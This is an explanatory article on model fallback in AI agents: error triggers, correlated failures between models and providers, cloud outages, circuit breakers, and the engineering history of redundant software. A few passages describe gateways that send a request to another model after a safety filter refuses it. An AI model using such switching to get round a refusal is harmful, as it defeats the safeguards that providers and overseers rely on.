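# Does switching to another language model after a failure protect against shared errors?

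## What does an agent do when it switches models after a failure?

Model fallback is the practice of passing a request or task to a second language model after the first one fails. Developers build it into AI agents, which are programs that work on a task by calling a language model repeatedly. At each step, the model receives the task, the history so far and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line, and returns either text or a request to run a tool. The software around the model, called the harness, writes the prompts, runs the tools, stores the results and makes the next call. The model usually runs on the machines of a provider, the company or service that answers those calls. The harness calls the primary model first and the backup model after a failure.

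A backup helps only if it does not fail on the same task for the same reason, which depends partly on what the switch changes. Pydantic's *Models and Providers*, part of the documentation for the agent framework Pydantic AI, lists more than forty services, some of which offer the same models. For example, an agent can reach Anthropic's Claude through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Calling the same model through another provider can get around an outage, but it will not fix a mistake that the model makes every time. A different model from the same company might avoid the mistake, but both models may be unavailable if the company's whole service fails.

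### One call, from error to result

Agno's *Fallback Models*, which documents a Python framework for building agents, gives an example agent GPT-5.4 mini as its primary model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its backup. The agent's harness sends the prompt and the conversation to OpenAI. If OpenAI's servers are overloaded, they return an error with a three-digit status code instead of an answer. Codes in the 400s generally mean that the provider rejected the request, and codes in the 500s that something broke on the provider's side. A common exception is 429, a rate limit, which means that the customer has sent too many requests in a short time and may succeed by waiting.

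After a failure, the harness first retries the same task with the same model before switching to another. Agno's example sets three retries, so the primary model gets up to four attempts. The harness waits longer before each retry, a scheme called exponential backoff, to give the server time to recover.

If the fourth attempt also fails, the fallback layer classifies the error, picks the list of backup models that the developer has assigned to that kind of error, and sends the request to the first model on the list, here Claude. Claude can be retried twice, so the chain makes at most seven calls, four to the primary model and three to Claude. If Claude returns a response, the agent continues with it, and an optional function records which model failed, which one replaced it and why. If Claude also fails and the list has no other model, the agent receives the primary model's original error.

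Agno picks its list of backup models once, based on the primary model's error. If the primary hits a rate limit and the backup then rejects the conversation as too long, Agno will not switch to the list that the developer prepared for long conversations.

Retrying a request can make an agent carry out the same action twice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, retries temporary failures up to ten times, but for this reason it stops resending a request once the model has completed a tool call.

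Frameworks also differ in how long the agent stays on the backup. In OpenHands' toolkit for software agents, the switch lasts for a single call, and the next request goes to the primary again (*LLM Fallback Strategy*). Claude Code keeps the backup until the end of the current turn, then tries the primary first on the user's next message (Anthropic's *Model configuration*). OpenClaw's agent stays on the backup from one message to the next and tests the primary every five minutes (*Model failover*). The longer the agent stays on the backup, the more of the task the backup completes on top of work that another model began.

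### Which failures can trigger a switch

A harness can act only on failures it can detect. Outages are the easiest to detect, because the provider returns an error code or doesn't reply at all. Rate limits and timeouts produce much the same signals. In each case the harness receives no answer, so it can detect the failure without judging an answer's quality.

Malformed output is a response that is empty, breaks off early or contains a tool request that the harness cannot read. An outage can cause this. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, the documentation of an agent called Hermes, describes a router that reports success but returns a line about a connection timeout as if the model had written it. Hermes checks for that line and treats the response as invalid, so the user does not receive it as the answer.

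Refusals are harder to catch with error codes. When a model or its safety filter declines a request, the provider may count this as a success. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal by the safety filter returns code 200, the usual code for success, and a field in the response marks it as a refusal. A harness that checks only for errors will miss it. Refusals also complicate measurement. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for evaluating models, by default treats a refusal as one more output and typically scores it zero. The institute's *Fallbacks* warns that this zero then looks the same as a genuine failure of the task.

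When a coding agent runs a project's tests on its own patch, a failed test is evidence about whether the patch is correct. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* recommends giving the model any errors it can recover from, such as bad tool output. Following this advice, the agent would send the failed test result back to the primary model instead of switching to another.

The last type of failure is a suspected wrong answer, which is fluent, complete and in the right format. It produces no error code, and often no test exists for it. To switch models in response, the harness needs an acceptance test, a check that determines whether to keep a result or call the backup.

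By default, frameworks mostly switch when a provider fails to deliver an answer, and they disagree about which of those failures count.

| Failure | Agno | Pydantic AI | Anthropic's Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error or overload | switches | switches | switches |
| Rate limit | switches | switches | does not switch |
| Lost connection | switches | switches | does not switch |
| Rejected access key | does not switch | switches | does not switch |
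| Conversation too long for the model | depends on the format of the error | switches | does not switch |
| Failed test or wrong answer | does not switch | does not switch | does not switch |

Pydantic and Agno handle a rejected access key differently. Pydantic switches to another model, on the grounds that a second provider may accept a request the first one rejected. In its example, an agent with an invalid OpenAI key gets its answer from Claude. Agno raises the error instead, which is less convenient but alerts the developer to the misconfigured key. Agno also passes on errors in the developer's own program without trying another model, which seems right, since switching models wouldn't fix a bug in that code.

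By default, Pydantic AI also switches models when a response is empty or does not match the expected format. Hermes switches after several such responses in a row.

Products differ in whether they switch models after a refusal by default. The fallback feature in Anthropic's own interface, once a developer turns it on, switches only when a safety filter declines a request. It returns rate limits, overloads and server errors to the caller unchanged. Agno's chain is built for those provider errors. *Model Fallbacks*, from OpenRouter, a gateway service that forwards requests to many providers, switches after rate limits, downtime and moderation refusals. Hermes shows a refusal to the user and does not retry it. Two products that advertise "fallback" can therefore have almost no triggers in common.

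Developers can add their own triggers for switching models. Pydantic AI accepts a function that inspects each response and can reject it, for instance because the model hit its length limit. Such a function could also run a test or ask another model to grade the response. The developer still pays for rejected responses. Pydantic also notes that these functions do not apply to streamed responses, which reach the user piece by piece before the whole response can be checked.

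### How fallback differs from retry, escalation, routing and voting

Retrying with the same model makes sense if the failure was due to chance, while switching makes sense if it had something to do with the model. Repeated runs can help determine which is more likely. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) sorts agent tasks by the results of several attempts by the same model. On some tasks the model succeeds in some runs and fails in others. It is able to do these tasks, but chance variation in its output sometimes leads it off course, so another attempt may succeed. On other tasks the model fails in every run, which the paper attributes to a gap in capability that better guidance alone cannot close. More retries are mostly wasted on these tasks, but a different model could help if it does not have the same gap. The sorting is rough in practice, because a few failed runs cannot distinguish a task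 that a model never solves from one that it solves occasionally.

Escalation means falling back to a stronger, usually more expensive model. One use of fallback listed in the OpenHands documentation is to start with a cheap model and switch to a more capable one on failure. By default, however, only temporary errors such as rate limits, timeouts and connection problems trigger the switch, so the agent stays with the cheap model if it promptly returns a wrong answer. To escalate when an answer is poor, the agent also needs a test of whether the answer is acceptable.

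Routing chooses a model before any attempt, based on a prediction about which one suits the request. A router might send requests with images to one model and plain text to another. Fallback switches models only after an observed failure.

Voting gives the same task to several models at once and combines their answers, for example by majority. It uses more compute than a fallback chain because every model runs every time, but it can outvote an error that no check would have caught. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) calls the voter, the part that combines the answers, a single point of failure because the system fails at least as often as the voter does, however many agents take part. An acceptance test is a similar point of failure in a fallback chain that switches on wrong answers, because the backup never runs if the test accepts a wrong answer.

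### The arithmetic of two models that fail together

Two models have independent failures if knowing that one failed on a task does not change the chance that the other fails on it. In a common-mode failure, by contrast, several components fail because of one shared cause. For two language models, the cause might be an ambiguous instruction that both misread, or a broken tool that gives both false data. A joint failure is any task on which both models fail, whether or not their wrong answers match. The rescue rate is the share of the primary model's failures that the backup then solves.

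One identity connects these terms:

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backup fails, given that the primary failed)

This formula holds whether or not the two models fail independently. The last factor is one minus the rescue rate, and it equals the backup's ordinary failure rate only when the failures are independent.

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 tasks with a primary model and switches to a backup when the primary fails. Each model fails on 20% of tasks overall, so the primary fails on 200. If failures are independent, the backup solves 80% of those 200 and leaves 40 unsolved, or 4% of the total. If the backup instead fails on 70% of the tasks the primary failed, it solves only 30% of them and leaves 140 unsolved, or 14% of the total.

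The backup fails on 200 of the 1,000 tasks in both cases, but in the second case 140 of those failures are on the 200 tasks that the primary also failed, and only 60 are on the 800 that the primary solved. Readers can't detect this overlap from separate benchmark scores for each model. Both results also depend on the harness noticing every failure and calling the backup each time, which is realistic for an outage but often too optimistic for a wrong answer.

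A shared cause can account for nearly all joint failures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* divides an agent's failures into a fraction γ that comes from a shared cause and a remainder that occurs independently in each agent. For two models that each fail with probability p, this gives a joint failure rate of roughly γp + ((1 − γ)p)². To reach the 14% in the example, γ has to be about 0.68. The shared cause then contributes 13.6 percentage points, and independent failures that happen to coincide contribute the other 0.4. Switching to a second model therefore recovers from nearly all of the independent failures, but not from the shared ones.

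Real agents' failures can be much further from independent than those in the example. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) ran pairs of agents on the same missions. In pairs where both agents used the same model, one failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both agents would fail on about 15% of missions. Both failed on 2,177 of the 2,418 missions where at least one did, which implies joint failure on about 36% of all missions. A second agent used as a backup would have succeeded on only around 8% of the missions the first one failed.

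In one arrangement, the second agent worked from the first agent's output, so errors could have spread from the first to the second. The effect also appeared when neither agent received the other's work, so this spread can't fully explain it. Pairs with different models failed together less often than pairs with the same model, but still more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

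## Does a second provider protect against outages?

Switching providers works best against outages, which are easy to detect and usually caused by the provider's machines rather than by the task. A server crash at one company does not affect another company's servers unless the two share a dependency. Switching helps less with a hard question, because every model may get it wrong.

Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time. An agent that relies on one of them loses about 44 hours a year. If the outages are independent, both providers are down at the same time 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. The 0.5% figure is realistic, since Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website.

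Suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime, 0.05% of the year, comes from a network service that both use. That service takes both down for more than four hours a year, about 20 times as long as their separate outages overlap by chance. Switching to the second provider still avoids about 90% of the first provider's downtime. Adding a third provider that uses the same network service would remove the minutes of chance overlap but would not reduce the four hours of shared downtime.

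### What two providers may still share

Many online services rent machines from the same few cloud companies, which group their data centers into regions. On October 19, 2025, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, a database service called DynamoDB failed in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). DynamoDB was back within three hours, but other services that needed it had failed as a result, and the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Signal stopped working and Slack and Zoom had problems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

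The fault was in a system that AWS had duplicated for safety. Three copies of a program, each in a separate group of data centers, updated the same address record, which customers' software uses to find the database. One copy fell behind and replaced a newer plan for the record with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which left the database without an address.

Customers who kept replicas of their data in other regions could still use them. But shared credentials caused problems in those regions too, and some customers could not sign in to AWS's console there. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, could not run queries with one common type of account in any region, because the software looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. An agent has a similar weakness if it fetches the access keys for both providers from one store, or reaches both through one gateway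 or one internet connection.

The harness can also fail. AWS servers that were already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones for hours. A harness that started a new server in that region for each task would have stalled no matter which model it called.

Content networks, which sit between websites and their visitors and deliver pages from nearby data centers, are another shared dependency. Cloudflare, which serves about 20% of the world's websites, failed on November 18, 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The change doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, which pushed the file past a fixed limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, most traffic recovered by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

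SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that the outage affected both chat services. A person who switched from ChatGPT's website to Claude's could have met the same failure. Agents were less exposed because they usually call a provider's API, the interface for programs, instead of its website. OpenAI reported that its websites failed for about three hours while its API and mobile apps kept working. Anthropic's incident notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), lists only the website as affected. Most agents that called these two APIs therefore did not need a backup that day.

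Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of September 3, 2026. The times below come from the companies' announcements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Service | Period of errors (UTC) | API affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 16:16 | yes |
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:00 | yes |
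| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, then a second period | not listed |

Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok failed within seven minutes of each other. SpaceXAI later confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners." Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's chips at a site described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. However, Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue" and named no outside company, so a shared cause is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI's problems began more than an hour later, and the company attributed them to a routing error.

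Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* describes the outages as overlapping rather than as a single common outage. The length of the overlap gives some reason to suspect a partial link. All three services had errors at once for 34 minutes. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time, two independent providers would produce that much overlap about once every two and a half years, and three would do so about once every 500 years. These figures are rough, since outages probably cluster in busy hours and not every call fails during a period of errors. Even so, a shared cause for Claude and Grok, plus a coincidental failure at OpenAI, explains the morning's errors better than three unrelated failures.

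An agent that switched from Claude to Grok that morning would have gone from one failing API to another. OpenAI did not list its API among the affected components, so a switch to OpenAI would probably have worked. To choose a good backup in advance, a developer would need to know whose data centers each provider uses, and providers do not always disclose this. BTW Media reported that in another incident, which affected 12 parts of OpenAI's API, OpenAI said it was working on a fix with a "downstream infrastructure provider" but did not name the company.

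Outages at a single company are much more common. The Next Web (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months. One of them, on July 25, 2026, affected the API, ChatGPT and Codex together. A second OpenAI model would have been a poor backup that day, while a model from another company could have taken over if it didn't rely on the same infrastructure.

A government can also make a model unavailable. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about ten times the yearly downtime of the provider in the example. Reaching the same models through a different cloud company would probably not get around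 such an order, so the backup has to be a different model. A backup from another American company may be subject to the same pressure. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Circuit breakers and retry storms

During a long outage, an agent that tries the primary model first on every call loses time on each failed attempt, and its retries add load to servers that are already failing. A circuit breaker stops these attempts by counting recent failures and, once they pass a threshold, sending all calls straight to the backup for a set period.

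Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes when Agentforce, the company's platform for business agents, switches providers. When a call to OpenAI fails with certain errors, Agentforce's gateway sends it to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If at least 40% of calls to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, the gateway stops trying OpenAI and sends everything to Azure. After 20 minutes, it returns to OpenAI if OpenAI has recovered.

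The long wait prevents the gateway from switching back and forth during a partial recovery. During Cloudflare's outage, its systems generated a new version of the faulty file every five minutes. At first some versions were good and others bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. A gateway that returned to its primary after the first successful call would have kept running into new errors. However, the wait also means that agents may stay on the backup for up to 20 minutes after the primary is healthy.

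Salesforce credits its design with 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but does not explain how it measured this. If the figure is right, OpenAI and Azure are rarely down together, since a shared dependency like the one in the example would cause five times that much downtime. The backup is the same model, so the arrangement protects only against outages.

Automatic switching can also respond to a false alarm. During the AWS outage, health checks failed on working machines because their network settings had not yet arrived. The automatic failover then took healthy capacity out of service, so some customers' applications lost connections. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 a.m. to bring the capacity back.

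A circuit breaker relieves the primary by moving its load to the backup, which may not have enough capacity. In *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), 100 simultaneous conversations switched to Google's Gemini on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. Gemini accepted a few and rejected the rest with rate-limit errors. The rejected conversations all retried together after exactly two seconds. At that pace, 100 conversations send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The gateway eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

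This is a retry storm, in which retries keep a service overloaded after the original problem has passed or moved elsewhere. Cloudflare had a milder version during its recovery, when retries and a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard until about 15:30.

The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, a random delay added to each wait so that clients don't all retry at once. Pandey and Singh's version doubles the wait after each attempt, up to 30 seconds, and adds a random delay of up to one second. They call this sufficient, but they report results only with Claude as the backup, so the results don't show that it worked against Gemini's limit. Jitter spreads requests out, but the backup still needs enough capacity to answer them. Even if all 100 conversations waited the full 30 seconds between attempts, they would send Gemini 200 requests a minute, and it accepts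 only 15.

### Amazon's case against rarely used backups

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never relies on fallback, a term it defines more narrowly than most AI frameworks do. Fallback means getting the result in a different way, while sending the request to another copy of the same service is failover. By this definition, Salesforce's switch to the same model on Azure is failover, and a switch from GPT to Claude is fallback.

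The article's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's retail website had started showing shipping speeds for every product. The database that held them could not keep up with the traffic, so each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent results. If a server's cache failed, the server fell back to querying the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database at once and locked it up. The whole website went down, and because Amazon's warehouses used the same database, they stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

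AWS argues from cases like this that a fallback path is hard to test, because engineers cannot easily recreate the overload in which it will run. A bug in the path may stay hidden until an outage triggers it years later, when the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. The backup can fail too. AWS also asks why a system would not always use a backup that is good enough to trust in an emergency. If the backup is slower or less capable, switching to it adds a second problem during the first. AWS generally prefers to make the primary path more reliable instead.

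A developer who rents a model mostly can't take that last option, since only the provider can make its servers more reliable. The 2001 outage is also an imperfect parallel. Amazon added the cache because the database could not carry the full load, whereas a large model provider normally serves far more traffic than one customer sends. The customer is more likely to hit its own rate limit at the backup provider, which may be low if it rarely uses the account. A large outage is harder to prepare for, because many customers may move to the same few backups at once, and no single customer can test that in advance.

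To deal with hidden faults, AWS suggests using the backup continuously, which it calls failover. For example, a developer could routinely send a tenth of requests to the second model. An expired access key or a tool format that the model cannot handle would then cause failures while the primary is available to take over. The backup's traffic would still rise tenfold if the primary failed. With an even split it would only double, but the two models would need to be about equally good at the job because the backup would handle half of all requests on normal days.

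A stricter version sends every request to both providers and uses one of the two responses. An outage then adds no load to the backup, which was already receiving every request. However, the developer pays for two models on every call, and an agent's harness must carry out only one model's tool requests. Salesforce uses a cheaper variant for slow responses. It sends a second call only if the first has not returned within a certain time, and uses whichever answer arrives first. This adds calls when responses are slow, which may be when the provider has the least spare capacity.

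### Does the conversation reach the backup?

Switching to a backup model can keep a service available but still fail the user if the backup does not receive the earlier conversation. Pandey and Singh tested this with 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. The first message stated a fact, such as the user's preference for Thai food. Unrelated messages followed, and the last message asked for the fact. The test software then simulated a failure of the primary model, GPT-4o mini, and passed the request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answer contained the fact.

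Over five runs, the backup gave the right fact in 744 of 750 switches (99.2%) when it received the full history. It never did when it received only the last message. In the six failures with full history, the backup left out a detail, such as the day in a date.

The zero follows from the design, since nobody can answer "Which cuisine did I say I prefer?" without the earlier message. The result is relevant to real gateways only if they discard the history, and Pandey and Singh's own description of them suggests that they generally do not. The paper calls sending only the last message the industry standard, but it also reports that LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, forwards "the identical request" to the next provider, and that a competitor, Portkey, resends the same content. In the test's format, every request already contains the whole conversation, so an identical copy would include the history.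 Salesforce also passes on earlier turns, although it adjusts how many.

Pandey and Singh work at Metriqual, which sells a gateway that forwards the conversation history, so they have an interest in making their baseline look bad. That baseline would be realistic for an application that leaves the conversation on the primary provider's servers and sends only each new message. If that provider goes down, the history becomes unavailable. A developer can avoid this by keeping a copy in the harness.

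A gateway that stores conversations can introduce a worse fault by mixing them up. In an early version of Pandey and Singh's test, all conversations shared one store. With 100 running at once, they overwrote each other's entries, and the share of switches that preserved the right fact fell to about 28%. The backup was receiving fragments of other conversations, which in a real product could expose one customer's data to another. Pandey and Singh fixed this by giving each conversation a separate copy of the store.

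The benchmark tests whether a model can recall one fact from a short chat. An agent's history is usually longer and includes tool calls, results and half-finished work. Forwarding all of it to the second model also passes on any mistakes the first model made.

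## What did earlier engineering find about backups that fail together?

A second provider is useful in an outage because it runs on separate machines, but separate machines do not help if they run the same faulty program. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up for this reason about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996.

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software. These computers used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active while the other ran alongside it as a backup, and the rocket's main computer would switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

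The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a routine that aligned the units before launch. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, although it was no longer needed. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number well below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after liftoff, the number exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

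The main computer then had no working unit to switch to. It treated the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

The hardware in both units was working. They shut down because their specification required it after any software error. The board attributes this rule to a habit in the Ariane program of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit with a damaged circuit makes sense because the other unit probably works, but a design fault is present in both. The board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping. It also found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but nobody had run one.

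### Recovery blocks and N-version programming

A second copy of a program has the same faults as the original, so engineers who wanted protection from design faults used different programs for the same job. They developed two main ways to combine these programs.

A recovery block, which Brian Randell described in 1975, tries the programs one at a time:

1. The system saves its current state.
2. It runs the primary program and applies an acceptance test to the result.
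3. If the result passes, the system keeps it and moves on.
4. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and runs an alternate program, whose result must pass the same test.
5. If no alternate passes, the block reports a failure.

Model fallback follows nearly the same sequence as a recovery block, with language models in place of the programs. But a recovery block tests every result, which most agent frameworks do not do by default. It also undoes the primary's work before the alternate starts, which an agent cannot do if it has already sent an email.

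Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a 1985 experiment in which professional programmers built a recovery block with one alternate. The recovery block masked about 70% of the failures the primary program would have had alone. The remaining 30% could include errors the acceptance test missed as well as failures the alternate shared.

In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen developed in the 1970s, several teams write programs from the same specification without contact with each other. All the programs run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority's answer, so nobody has to write an acceptance test. The system fails if most of the programs are wrong. If three programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 0.03% of inputs.

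A system with two programs can respond safely when they disagree, even though it cannot take a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give two examples. In the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between the outputs of two programs disconnects the automatic control of the slats and flaps, and the crew can still land by other procedures. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement turned the signals red. Such systems can cope with both programs failing at once if their answers differ, but they cannot detect the error if both give the same wrong answer.

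Independent failures would also greatly reduce the testing needed. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 consecutive tests without a failure. Two programs with independent failures could meet the same target if each failed no more than once in 100 demands, which about 460 tests of each would be enough to show. However, the failures would first have to be shown to be independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot show this at the very high reliability life-critical software needs.

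### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

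The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. At these failure rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together. The test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence with 99% confidence.

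Pairs of programs differed greatly in how many failures they shared, so a developer who chose a backup by its overall failure rate could have picked the wrong one. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on less than 0.1% of all inputs, but it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. The least reliable program in the experiment failed ten times as often as the Irvine one, but on only 36 of those 323 inputs, so as a backup it would have prevented 89% of the Virginia program's failures.

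Many joint failures occurred because several students independently made the same mathematical mistakes. The programs had to determine, for example, whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 degrees, with the other two points in the same direction, or 180 degrees, with them in opposite directions. More than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs, and the students largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest.

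Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) rejected the result. They said the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, argue that counting identical faults does not show whether programs will fail together. Their own programs often failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Voters and backups depend on programs not failing together, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for this. They add that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment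 with published failure rates.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. He argued that a voter passes on a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors, so a case where most programs fail in different ways should not count as a failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. Joseph's definition suits a railway signal that can turn red, but not a flight control system that has to keep working. It doesn't suit model fallback either, because two different wrong answers still leave the task unsolved.

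Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the question they tested. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected independence, and John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, took part in it. However, the original experiment covered only one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and again rejected independence.

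### Why programs fail together even without contact

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that programs written independently can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for the job that would fail on x. If two teams work separately, each team's program is like a random draw from this pool. On any given input, the two programs therefore fail independently, so

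P(both fail on x) = θ(x)²

In use, the system meets many different inputs. Averaging over them gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The last step holds because variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The term (mean of θ)² is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. Variance is never negative, so on average joint failures are at least that common. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

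Suppose θ is 0.02 on 90% of inputs and 0.6 on the other 10%. Each program then fails on 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.8% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.078², or 0.6%, of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6%. The backup fails on about 47% of the inputs where the primary fails, so the rescue rate is 53% instead of 92%.

The rescue rate falls because the primary's failure is evidence that the input is hard, and the backup is much more likely to fail on hard inputs than on easy ones. Out of 1,000 inputs, the primary fails on 60 of the 100 hard ones and 18 of the 900 easy ones. An input therefore has a 77% chance of being hard if the primary failed on it, compared with 10% for inputs overall.

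*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model for machinery by R. P. Hughes and illustrates it with two cooling pumps of the same type. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on only 0.02% of inputs, but some inputs are harder than others. A voting system would need 17 such programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while an engineer who assumed independent failures would expect five to be enough.

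Eckhardt and Lee also show that adding programs can make a vote worse, because the majority tends to be wrong on any input that more than half the programs would fail. In the example with θ of 0.02 and 0.6, a vote among three programs fails on 6.6% of inputs, slightly better than 7.8% for a single program. As more programs are added, the rate rises toward 10%, because the majority is wrong on nearly every hard input. A fallback chain with a perfect acceptance test avoids this, since it needs only one correct program. A chain of three fails on 2.2% of inputs, and a chain of five on 0.8%.

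These results are averages over all the programs that people might write. A particular pair may share far fewer failures, as the least reliable program in Knight and Leveson's experiment did with the one from Virginia. Engineers cannot use the theory to identify such a pair in advance. To estimate θ for a single input, they would need many separately written programs for the same job, which Littlewood and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

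### Can deliberately different methods beat independence?

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to programs built by deliberately different methods, A and B. The teams might have to use different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method then has its own θ, and a covariance replaces the variance:

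P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If those inputs tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be if A and B failed independently.

Suppose A and B each have a θ of 0.02 on 90% of inputs and 0.6 on the other 10%, as before, but their hard inputs are not always the same. Each program still fails on 7.8% of inputs.

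| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6% | 53% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 75% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 92% |
| 0% | 0.3% | 97% |

When all the hard inputs coincide, the result matches Eckhardt and Lee's. Chance would produce an overlap of 10%, so at that level the covariance is zero and the failures are independent. With no overlap, B is a better backup than an independent program would be.

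Littlewood thinks negative covariance may be very rare in practice, but mixing methods can help without it. If two programs built with method A are on average as reliable as two built with method B, then one of each is on average at least as reliable as either pair. This may not hold if method A's programs are clearly better, because the gain from mixing may not make up for the weaker program.

Different methods also cannot correct an error in the requirements that all the teams receive. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written programs for its 777 aircraft partly because keeping them separate would have restricted the contact between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus made the opposite choice and required different development methods for its A320's flight control software.

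Detailed instructions can also make programs more alike. Knight and Leveson point out that the UCLA study's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms. The teams wrote in six programming languages, but their programs differed mostly in superficial ways.

### The beta factor in nuclear safety

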